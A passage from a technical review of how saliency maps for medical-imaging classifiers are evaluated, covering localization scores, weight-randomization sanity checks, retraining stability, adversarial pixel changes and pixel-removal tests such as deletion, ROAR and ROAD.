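But many people use the maps to find lesions. *Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning* describes Grad-CAM as widely used to detect and locate lesions in mammograms. For a radiologist who wants to know where to look, a map that misses the cancer has failed, whether the error comes from the saliency method or the network. Localization scores are the right test for this use, and on current evidence most maps score poorly.

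Arun and colleagues recommend training a detection or segmentation network whenever the user wants to know an abnormality's location. Radiologists must mark a large number of scans to train one, which saliency maps were supposed to make unnecessary. The improvement over saliency maps depends on the disease. For pneumothorax, the U-Net's AUPRC was 80% higher than XRAI's, while for pneumonia the RetinaNet's was only 15% higher.

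## Randomizing and retraining the network

When a saliency map doesn't match a radiologist's marking, the mismatch often can't show whether the network or the saliency method is at fault. Randomization tests work without the marking. They check whether the map of a scan changes when the network's weights are randomized or when the network is retrained on random labels.

Published results conflict, however. Guided Backpropagation failed on photographs in 2018 and later passed on chest radiographs. Grad-CAM passed both of those tests but then failed on radiographs of the arm and hand. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the criteria used to judge whether two maps match.

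### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. The first replaces the weights in stages:

1. Compute the map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the layer below, keep the layers above it random, and continue down to the first layer.
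4. After each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

This procedure is called cascading randomization. The researchers also randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, so the network can only memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it got more than 95% of the training labels right, although it could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If shuffling the diagnoses of CT scans leaves a map unchanged, the map cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Unlike the first test, this one requires a full training run.

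The researchers ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They ran the label test only on the small networks. To compare maps, they used SSIM, rank correlation with and without the signs of the values, and a measure of whether edges in the two maps run in the same directions. They set no threshold for passing, but to see how unrelated maps would score, they compared two maps of random noise, which had an SSIM below 0.001.

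The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods pass the test. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed at any stage. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a skeletal radiograph, and the guided map looked virtually the same with trained weights as with random weights in every layer.

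In the label test, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's patches became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly but still traced most of the digit. Someone who saw only the map from the network trained on nonsense labels would probably have found it reasonable.

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. On the photographs, Grad-CAM's maps after randomization were about as similar to its original maps by SSIM as Guided Backpropagation's were, and both methods were at the top of the range. A study that used only SSIM, with the same pass mark for every method, would have either passed both or failed both.

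### Why Integrated Gradients both passed and failed

For Integrated Gradients, the result depends on whether the maps keep the signs of their values. When Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values, the maps kept a high rank correlation with the originals, and the bird in one photograph stayed recognizable after several blocks of the network had been randomized. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

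Integrated Gradients with a black reference assigns zero to every black pixel, whatever the gradient is. Suppose an image is one-fifth white pixels and four-fifths black, and two networks have unrelated random gradients. Both maps are nonzero only on the white pixels. If the maps are compared by absolute value, every white pixel ranks above every black pixel in both, and the rank correlation is about 0.98. If the signs are kept, a white pixel is as likely to rank at the bottom as at the top, and the correlation is about 0.

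So a correlation of 0.98 can come entirely from the image. Brain MRI has the same structure, with a bright head on a black background, and Integrated Gradients could fail a test that compares absolute values there for almost any network. Comparing signed values can lead to the opposite mistake, because most heat maps on a clinician's screen don't show signs, and two such maps can look alike even when their signed values are unrelated.

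### Chest and upper-limb radiographs

Arun and colleagues ran the cascading test on their InceptionV3 chest networks, comparing maps by SSIM and keeping the signs of the map values. For each method, they set the pass mark at the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network, with the two maps in each pair coming from different radiographs. A method passes if, once all the weights are randomized, the SSIM between a radiograph's new map and its original map is below this average. The reasoning is that randomizing the whole network should change a map at least as much as switching to another patient's radiograph does.

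In a 2022 conference abstract, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to "Explain" Deep Learning Algorithms*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues applied the same framework to upper-limb radiographs. They used 40,561 images from a Stanford dataset and networks that classify radiographs as normal or abnormal.

The table compares the verdicts. In the two chest columns, the first number is the SSIM between the trained network's maps and the fully random network's maps, and the second is the pass mark. A dash means the study gave no verdict on the method.

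| Method | Photographs and digits, 2018 | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Upper limb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | pass | 0.250 / 0.239, fail | 0.173 / 0.200, pass | pass |
| SmoothGrad | – | 0.565 / 0.314, fail | 0.253 / 0.315, pass | fail |
| Integrated Gradients | depends on sign | 0.306 / 0.239, fail | 0.230 / 0.212, fail | pass |
| Smooth Integrated Gradients | – | 0.567 / 0.501, fail | 0.324 / 0.600, pass | pass |
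| Grad-CAM | pass | 0.430 / 0.435, pass | 0.369 / 0.542, pass | fail |
| XRAI | – | 0.814 / 0.631, fail | 0.723 / 0.646, fail | fail |
| Guided Backpropagation | fail | 0.355 / 0.359, pass | 0.234 / 0.299, pass | – |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail | 0.409 / 0.627, pass | 0.494 / 0.564, pass | – |

No method passes every time. Only XRAI has consistent results, failing all three times, although it was the best at locating abnormalities in both radiograph studies.

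Some of the results are within sampling error of the pass mark. For pneumothorax, Guided Backpropagation passed by 0.004 and Grad-CAM by 0.005. The SSIM of single pairs had a standard deviation of roughly 0.08 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.11 for Grad-CAM, so the standard errors of an average over 50 pairs are about 0.011 and 0.015. Both methods could easily have failed on another random draw of 50 pairs. Guided Backpropagation also stayed above its pass mark until the randomization reached the lowest layer, which Arun and colleagues count as a limitation.

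Using a separate pass mark for each method matters even more. On pneumothorax, the plain gradient maps changed the most of all eight (SSIM 0.250) and still failed, while the Grad-CAM maps changed less (0.430) and passed. A single pass mark of 0.35 would have passed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on both diseases and failed Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI on both. Those results would be closer to the upper-limb results than to the published chest results. The abstract by Venkatesh and colleagues gives no SSIM values or pass marks, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

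Separate pass marks for each method make some sense, since smooth patches resemble each other more than specks do, but they also make the test easier for methods whose maps look alike from patient to patient, because those methods get higher pass marks. A method that drew the same blob for every patient would have a pass mark of 1, and any change in its map would be enough to pass. For a method with very noisy maps, any two maps are about equally dissimilar, whether they come from two patients or from a trained and a random network. The plain gradient seems close to this case, since its two similarity scores differ by 0.011 for pneumothorax and by 0.027 in the opposite direction for pneumonia.

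Test results for the same disease can change with the similarity measure. An earlier short paper from the same group, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), used rank correlation and the overlap with radiologists' boxes on the pneumonia radiographs. Grad-CAM got much worse with random weights. The plain gradient, Smooth Integrated Gradients and XRAI did not get significantly worse, either with random weights or after retraining on shuffled labels. However, the plain gradient and Smooth Integrated Gradients both passed when the larger study measured similarity with SSIM.

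### Does a failed method ignore the network?

Arun and colleagues interpret XRAI's failure as invariance to the trained parameters. Their localization results make that doubtful, because XRAI located both diseases significantly better with trained weights than with random ones. XRAI's patches come from the scan, so its maps of one radiograph share all their outlines, whatever the weights. This alone probably gives those maps a higher SSIM than maps of two different patients. A fairer test for XRAI would compare how the trained and randomized networks rank the patches.

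Guided Backpropagation, by contrast, passed the test on pneumonia, but its maps located the disease no better with trained weights than with random ones.

The disagreement with the 2018 result on Guided Backpropagation is harder to explain. It is partly due to a different threshold for passing. But an SSIM of 0.234 or 0.355 indicates a large change in itself, and Adebayo and colleagues saw almost no change, including on their skeletal radiograph. The outcome may depend on what the network has to recognize.

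### The task as a confounder

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a trained network and a random network can produce matching maps because of the picture, and that such a match is no evidence against the saliency method. Each picture in the digit dataset contains only a digit. A trained network should use the digit, so the correct map shows it. A random network also responds to the digit, since nothing else is in the picture, so its map shows the digit too. Many photographs in the standard datasets likewise have a single centered object.

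They formalize this with a causal graph in which the task affects both the trained network and the images used for testing. To isolate the effect of the network, one has to average over tasks:

effect for image x = Σ over tasks t of [map from the network trained on t − map from a random network] × probability of task t given x.

The 2018 test includes only one natural task for each image. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which the correct map and the random one should differ. In one, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to identify which ones. In another, some pictures contained a digit and a rectangle or circle, and one network had to name the digit while another had to name the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. A third task paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The network was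 right about 77% of the time on this task.

Guided Backpropagation passed in all of these cases. Its map highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer either method based on the sanity checks. They accept that a map should depend on the network, but conclude that the test may be too weak to tell methods apart.

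The evidence consists mostly of example pictures without similarity scores. It also doesn't justify using Guided Backpropagation at a hospital whose task is one where the maps stay the same. But it suggests an explanation for the conflicting results. A chest radiograph shows many structures, and the sign of disease may occupy a small part of the film, as in the tasks with several objects. In a film of a child's skeleton, the signs of age may be in most of the bones, which would make this task more like the one with a single digit. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

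### Noise and the order of randomization

The randomization test also favours noisy saliency maps. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that Guided Backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on this test, yet clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on a test that covers parts of the image and records the classifier's score. They give two reasons why the randomization test could be misleading.

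One is in the SSIM formula. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, and if the two maps also have equal means, the SSIM shrinks to

C₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂).

With variances of 0.05 and the usual C₂ of 0.0009, this is 0.009, an almost perfect result for two maps that carry no information. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, no map can do better on average than one with zero covariance. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which would help explain the plain gradient's good results in 2018. One can't tell from a low SSIM whether a map changed because the network did or because the method is noisy. The separate pass marks in the chest study partly correct for this, since a noisy method also gets a low pass mark.

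The other reason is that the test starts from the top layer, which leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to a part of the image, such as the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, whether or not its weights are random. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Some similarity between the two maps is correct, and a method can only remove it by adding noise. The researchers randomized the upper part of VGG-16 and found that the maps still marked the same faces, hats and outlines, while grass and water stayed blank.

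Randomizing one layer of a ResNet can leave the output similar to the original, because skip connections copy each block's input past the block and so preserve much of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomized a late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones, and the saliency map stayed largely the same, as it should if the network still computes something similar.

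The toy classifier shows how far this can go. Its last layer multiplies the ReLU unit and pixel c by −1 each. Random weights p and q turn the score into

z = 2 + p × max(0, 1 − a − b) + q × c.

For the image with a = b = 0.2 and c = 0, Integrated Gradients with a black reference gives (0.2, 0.2, 0) for the original classifier and (−0.2p, −0.2p, 0) for the randomized one. After taking absolute values and rescaling, both maps are (1, 1, 0), whatever p is. Integrated Gradients would therefore fail the test, even though it correctly marked both signs of disease. Its map changes only if the weights inside the ReLU unit are also randomized or the comparison skips the absolute values. Guided Backpropagation gives (0, 0, −1) for the original classifier, wrongly leaving out both signs of disease. If p is positive, the signal now gets through the ReLU unit and the map becomes (−p, −p, q), so the map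 changes in about half of all random draws.

Given these objections, a hospital that wants to use the test should randomize all the layers, keep the signs of the map's values if they are meaningful for the method, and report the similarity of unrelated maps next to the result. It should run the test on its own network and scans, because passing on photographs doesn't show that a method would pass on scans.

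### What a pass proves

A pass shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, so a map that highlights the wrong place can still pass. Suppose a new method takes the maps from any method that passes and flips them left to right. The flipped maps from the trained and random networks are exactly as similar to each other as the originals were, so with the same pass mark, the new method passes by the same margin even though it highlights the wrong lung.

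A clear failure, such as the one on the skeletal radiograph, is more informative. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to rule out methods for tasks that depend on the network. They describe the paper as a step towards better evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

### Training the same network twice

Suppose a hospital retrains its network and the new version is just as accurate. If the heat map for the same patient now highlights the other lung, a radiologist will wonder which map to believe. Eitel and Ritter studied this kind of question in *Testing the Robustness of Attribution Methods* (2019), using networks that recognize Alzheimer's disease on MRI. Arun and colleagues cite the paper as one of several that found serious problems with saliency maps.

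Arun and colleagues trained a second InceptionV3 from a different starting point and compared its maps with those of the first, which they call repeatability. They also compared InceptionV3's maps with those of a DenseNet-121, which they call reproducibility. The three networks performed about equally well. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.889 for the first InceptionV3, 0.907 for the second and 0.909 for the DenseNet. For pneumonia, all three AUCs were between 0.927 and 0.940.

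XRAI was the most stable method on both diseases. For pneumothorax, its maps had an SSIM of 0.643 between the two InceptionV3 networks and 0.487 between InceptionV3 and DenseNet. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable, with an SSIM of 0.176. Two U-Nets trained to outline the pneumothorax scored 0.976. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.836 between training runs and was the only method to beat the two RetinaNets trained for localization, which scored 0.802.

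The comparison with the U-Net is a little unfair. Both U-Nets learned to reproduce the same radiologists' outlines, while the classifiers trained without any outlines. The image of a pneumothorax outline is also mostly black, and two mostly black images have a high SSIM almost automatically. The researchers' lower benchmark, an SSIM of 0.5, is the midpoint of the scale and has no particular meaning for these maps.

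The pass marks from the randomization test make a better benchmark, because they record how similar the maps of two different patients are.

| SSIM between maps | XRAI, pneumothorax | XRAI, pneumonia | SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | SmoothGrad, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients, same network | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.314 | 0.315 |
| Same patient, trained and random network | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.253 |
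| Same patient, two training runs | 0.643 | 0.836 | 0.176 | 0.270 |
| Same patient, InceptionV3 and DenseNet | 0.487 | 0.754 | above 0.176 | 0.184 |

For pneumothorax, XRAI's maps of the same patient from two training runs were barely more similar than its maps of two different patients, and SmoothGrad's were less similar. With both methods, a trained network's maps also resembled those of a random network more than those of an equally good trained one. XRAI did much better on pneumonia, where retraining changed the map less than switching patients did. These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.565 and 0.176 is large enough to matter.

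Grad-CAM's stability depended on the disease, with SSIM above 0.5 in both comparisons for pneumonia and in neither for pneumothorax. Its map comes from a grid of only 10 × 10 cells, and Arun and colleagues point out that changing a single cell has a large effect once the map is enlarged. In the group's short paper, which used rank correlation, Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps across the two architectures. In Venkatesh and colleagues' study of the upper limb, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and XRAI passed the tests for both kinds of stability, while Smooth Integrated Gradients passed only the test for repeatability. According to the abstract, no method met all four criteria, so Integrated Gradients, which met the other three, apparently failed on localization.

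### Should two equally accurate networks give the same map?

A faithful method does not necessarily give the same map when a network is retrained. Suppose that the bright signs a and b always occur together in the toy training data. One network might learn to use only a and another only b. They would be equally accurate, but their correct maps would be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A method that gave both networks the same map would be more stable but less faithful. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the maps of different networks need not match, but they consider some stability desirable.

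Whether a saliency map should stay the same after retraining depends on its use. A researcher looking for a new sign of disease needs a map that survives retraining, because a region that matters in only one training run reflects that run more than the disease. A radiologist who treats the map as a finding in the patient needs this too. A developer checking whether a particular network relies on a hospital's marker needs that network's own map, because averaging maps from several networks would make its reliance on the marker harder to see.

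When two networks' maps differ, the saliency method can still be the cause. To check, a developer can cover the region that only one map highlights and run both networks again. If the score falls only for the network whose map highlights that region, the networks do differ and the maps are right. If both scores fall equally, at least one map is wrong. The AUC can't replace this check because it measures how well a network ranks patients, not which sign it uses.

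### Small changes to the scan

A map can also be unstable while the network stays the same. In *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* (2022) and, in more detail, *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024), Zhang, Chao and colleagues made tiny changes to the pixels of chest radiographs to change the map without changing the prediction, or the reverse. They trained a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121 on five findings and tested seven saliency methods.

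In the first experiment, an optimization program searched for a change that would reverse the prediction but keep the map the same. The changes it found lowered the AUC from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, so the networks ranked nearly every patient with a finding below those without it. The maps stayed similar to the originals, with average SSIM values of 0.76 to 0.88. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) fell from 67.1% to 2% while the highlighted regions stayed much the same.

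In the second experiment, the program instead kept the prediction and made the map look more like a square in the top right corner. The AUC stayed at 0.88, and the new maps had an SSIM of 0.65 to 0.94 with the square but only 0.32 to 0.54 with the original map.

In both experiments, the researchers correlated the size of the change in the prediction with the size of the change in the map. They call this the prediction-saliency correlation, and a value of 1 would mean the two always move together. It was at most 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second.

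A low correlation doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. If a classifier is just a weighted sum of the pixels, its gradient is the same for every image. The map doesn't change even when the score goes from very high to very low, so the plain gradient would fail the first experiment on the one kind of network it explains perfectly. A map that marks where the evidence lies can also stay the same when that evidence goes from strong to weak. With Integrated Gradients, the sum of the attributions has to fall with the class score, but Zhang and colleagues' measure of change effectively compares relative brightness, which leaves that sum out.

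The maps that moved in the second experiment may also be partly accurate. For ResNet and DenseNet, Grad-CAM's values before rescaling are contributions to the score, so if its map shows the corner, cells in the corner raised the score for the altered film. In that case the alteration changed both the map and how the network reached its prediction, which is worrying for the hospital but is a fault in the network.

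Zhang and colleagues also made altered radiographs with their own networks and fed them to a commercial prototype. Its average AUC fell by 8.6%, while its saliency maps kept an SSIM above 0.88 with those for the original radiographs. The effect was much smaller than on their own networks, but they produced it without access to the prototype's internals.

Two radiologists tried to pick the altered film from each of 270 pairs of original and altered films. The more experienced reader was right in 44.8% of the pairs and the other in 23.3%. The paper's explanation is that the more experienced reader had a better eye for the changes. But if the readers had to choose one film from each pair, guessing would give 50%. A score of 23.3% is too far below that to be chance, so the less experienced reader probably did see a difference and mostly mistook the original for the altered film.

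An optimization program had to search for all these alterations, so the experiments show that such films exist, but not how often a different exposure setting or a slightly turned patient would have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues list variation between patients and imaging settings as future work.

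## Removing the highlighted pixels

If a map marks the pixels a classifier uses, removing those pixels should lower the class score. Most numerical tests of faithfulness rely on this idea. They don't require a radiologist, and unlike a randomization test, they can distinguish a correct map from its mirror image. But as with occlusion maps, the values that replace the removed pixels can themselves lower the score by making the scan look unnatural.

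### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, proposed two removal measures along with it. They wanted a test that does not depend on human markings.

The deletion score takes three steps:

1. Rank the pixels of the image by saliency.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, a few at a time, and run the classifier after each step.
3. Plot the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

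A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the most salient pixels first, so a large area is good.

In the toy classifier, z = 2 − max(0, 1 − a − b) − c, the image is a = b = 1 and c = 0. Deletion turns pixels black one at a time, in the order the map ranks them. If a map ranks the two bright signs, a and b, first, the scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the area under the curve is 1.5. If a map ranks c first, the scores are 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the area is 1.83. A lower area is better in deletion, so the map of the bright signs does better. It also does better in insertion from a black image, where a higher area is better, with 1.83 against 1.5 for the second map.

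On real images, the two measures can disagree. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, because a spread-out map also restores secondary evidence. The paper favors deletion, whose first images are still close to the original. The preprint *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured how unusual the altered images were for a photograph classifier. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike its training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly normal images.

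The result also depends on which part of the curve a study counts. In a similar test described in the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Integrated Gradients lowered the output fastest at first, but then the output levelled off.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how much of the fall in accuracy can come from unfamiliar images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there.

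ROAR (remove and retrain) tests networks on the same kind of altered images they were trained on. The software computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the most salient 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. It then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If their accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels carried information about the class.

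They checked this on artificial data with 16 numbers per example, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put the 12 useless numbers first. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed numbers in that order without retraining the model, so the bad ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless numbers were gone.

On three sets of photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking and no better than a simple edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. To test 18 methods and variants, the researchers created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

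ROAR has a more basic problem than computing time, because the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Suppose a pneumonia network relies on a metal token in the corner of the film, and a faithful map marks the token. After the software removes the token from every film, a new network can learn to use the lungs instead and may be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the faithful map a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant cue has gone, so they recommend testing several removal levels. That helps if the map eventually ranks the other cues highly, but a map faithful to the original network need not do so.

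ROAR also seems to give blurry maps better scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to small photographs. Removing up to 70% of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not lower accuracy, while removing those chosen by Grad-CAM did. The researchers suspected that this was because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, it did as well as Grad-CAM.

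*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) confirms that processing a map without using the network or the data can often improve its ROAR score, even though such processing cannot add information about the network. A likely reason is that a blurry map removes whole areas, while a speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels from which a new network can infer what is missing.

### Filling from neighbouring pixels

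Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can use the location of the removed pixels as a clue. Suppose a network distinguishes enlarged hearts from pneumothorax. If the maps are good, the removed pixels would be over the heart in one group of X-rays and at the edge of the lung in the other. A retrained network could tell the diseases apart from that location, so its accuracy would stay high and the good maps would score badly.

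Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage. They express it with mutual information I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask (the shape of the holes), then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the test should measure, the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask still adds once the altered image is known. If the holes are a uniform grey, the altered image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and all of the mask's class information counts toward the left side.

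The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify small photographs from the masks alone, without the pixel values. With one method's masks, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to see. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

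pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours).

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the averaging.

One test of the remedy, filling removed pixels from their neighbours, compared two orders of removal. Removing the most salient pixels first should lower the classifier's accuracy quickly, and removing the least salient first should lower it slowly. A good method should do well in both orders, but with a uniform fill, the rankings of eight methods in the two orders were unrelated (rank correlation −0.01). One version of SmoothGrad was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. Filling from neighbours raised the correlation to 0.61.

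It also made retraining largely unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 when the most salient pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least salient were removed first. Testing one method without retraining took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

On scans, the averaging can make a correct map look wrong. If the map marks only the middle of a large opacity, the neighbouring pixels are also white, so the fill restores the opacity and the score barely changes. Song and colleagues found that ROAD, like ROAR, rates blurry maps more highly, which fits this explanation.

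The difference between the results of the two orders is called the symmetric relevance gain, and it averages zero for an uninformative map. It was above zero in 94% to 99% of the mammogram views that Jaheen tested with ROAD's fill, so most of those maps scored better than an uninformative map would on average.

### Four ways to mask a breast MRI

The breast MRI preprint by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much the masking matters on medical images. Their network classifies each single-breast scan as no lesion, benign or malignant. One transformer processes the slices and another combines them. The team held out 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing.

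They compared seven saliency methods. Two of them, last-layer attention and Attention Rollout, use only the attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on the others, so they give an image the same map for every class. The other five, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout, also use gradients of a class score. Gradient Attention Rollout weights the attention in each layer by the gradients and multiplies the results together.

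The team removed patches in four ways. Three filled the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's attention calculation, so it needs no fill. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for the class-specific methods, where lower is better.

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
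|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black fill, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. With black fill alone, none of the maps would have seemed informative. With attention masking, the best two methods scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512.

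The random row suggests that a few patches of the team's "black" or "white" ruined the prediction wherever they were. Both values lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so the network had probably never seen anything like them. If the curves follow the probability of the true class, a network that gave the same output for every scan would average 1/3 over the three classes, which is close to the random row's 0.355. When the fill does this much damage, the result hardly depends on which patches a map picks first.

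In the deletion tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the first two places under all four kinds of masking, and HiResCAM came last each time. The top two swapped places only by margins well within the error. The masking mainly changed whether the differences between methods were visible, so these results support a weaker claim than the preprint's conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the masking. The preprint also gives a second figure for GMAR with attention masking, about 0.445 instead of 0.412, which would put it below HiResCAM.

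The type of curve changed the methods' ranking more clearly. On insertion with attention masking, HiResCAM came third (0.583), behind Grad-CAM (0.637) and Gradient Attention Rollout (0.621), while a random order scored 0.505. Over the first 30% of deletion steps, where lower scores are better, Gradient Attention Rollout (0.110) was slightly ahead of Grad-CAM (0.117).

Much of Grad-CAM's lead came from information about the class. When the team averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind last-layer attention at 0.407. Attention maps can't show evidence for a particular class, so a comparison that ignores this difference gives class-specific methods an advantage.

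The network's accuracy was only 0.57, though it was better at recognizing malignant scans, with an AUC of 0.81. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that a method should be faithful to a weak network too. But if a network starts out unsure, its probability has less room to fall, and small differences between methods are harder to detect.

Attention masking is the most sensible of the four options, but it only works for transformers, because a convolutional network needs a value at every pixel. A transformer may also respond oddly to missing patches if it had none in its training data, so masking doesn't guarantee a neutral test.

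Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, had earlier compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout on four transformers, using blood cell images and breast ultrasound scans. They report that Grad-CAM was consistently better, but in their tables it won ten of 16 comparisons, tied one and lost five. All five losses were on two of the transformers, ViT and Swin. On deletion alone, each method won four comparisons.

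They also conclude that a transformer called DINO is the easiest to explain, because its Grad-CAM maps had the best scores. That is harder to establish, since a network whose confidence falls easily when pixels are masked will have a low deletion score with any map. Testing each network by removing pixels in random order would have helped to rule this out.

### Better localization without better faithfulness

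Akter and colleagues asked whether training a network to produce more consistent maps also makes the maps more faithful. They trained two networks to classify three types of brain tumor, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One network had ordinary training. For the other, they added a term to the training objective that compares Grad-CAM maps before and after a change such as flipping the image. The map of the flipped image should match the flipped map of the original and differ from the maps of other images. The training did not use the tumor outlines.

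| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of saliency inside the tumor | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF removes whole regions instead of single pixels, starting with the region that has the highest average saliency. Both localization measures improved. Of the three faithfulness measures, insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical variation between the five test groups (0.06 to 0.07), so there is no good evidence that faithfulness changed.

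The pituitary tumors show how much localization and removal scores can differ. With ordinary training, the network classified 94.9% of them correctly, but the peak of the map fell on the tumor in only 7.1% of cases. The maps were therefore poor by localization, but their deletion score of 0.07 and IROF of 0.91 were both excellent. The network may have used something outside the tumor, since earlier research had shown that the tumor type in this dataset can be predicted from other cues, such as the choice of brain slice.

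But the removal scores may be misleading. For meningiomas, another of the three types, the insertion score was 0.96, so the probability must have been high when very little of the image was visible. One explanation is that the network classifies almost any heavily masked image as a meningioma. The probability of a pituitary tumor would then fall sharply after a few removals, whichever pixels the map highlighted. Removing pixels in random order would also have tested this.

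Researchers therefore need to measure localization and faithfulness separately, and can't assume that improving one has improved the other. Akter and colleagues add that researchers should measure the property they trained for, but they did not measure the consistency of their own maps and show it only in examples.

### Does the test favour methods that resemble it?

A deletion test works much like occlusion. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) therefore argues that removal tests measure how similar two attribution methods are, rather than faithfulness. The problem is even plainer with a test of completeness, because complete methods pass it trivially, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes.

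The toy classifier shows how the choice of fill can determine which map scores better. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for the same two maps and three fills, where a smaller area is better.

| Fill used in the test | Map that ranks a and b first | Map that ranks c first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| White | 1.83 | 1.17 |
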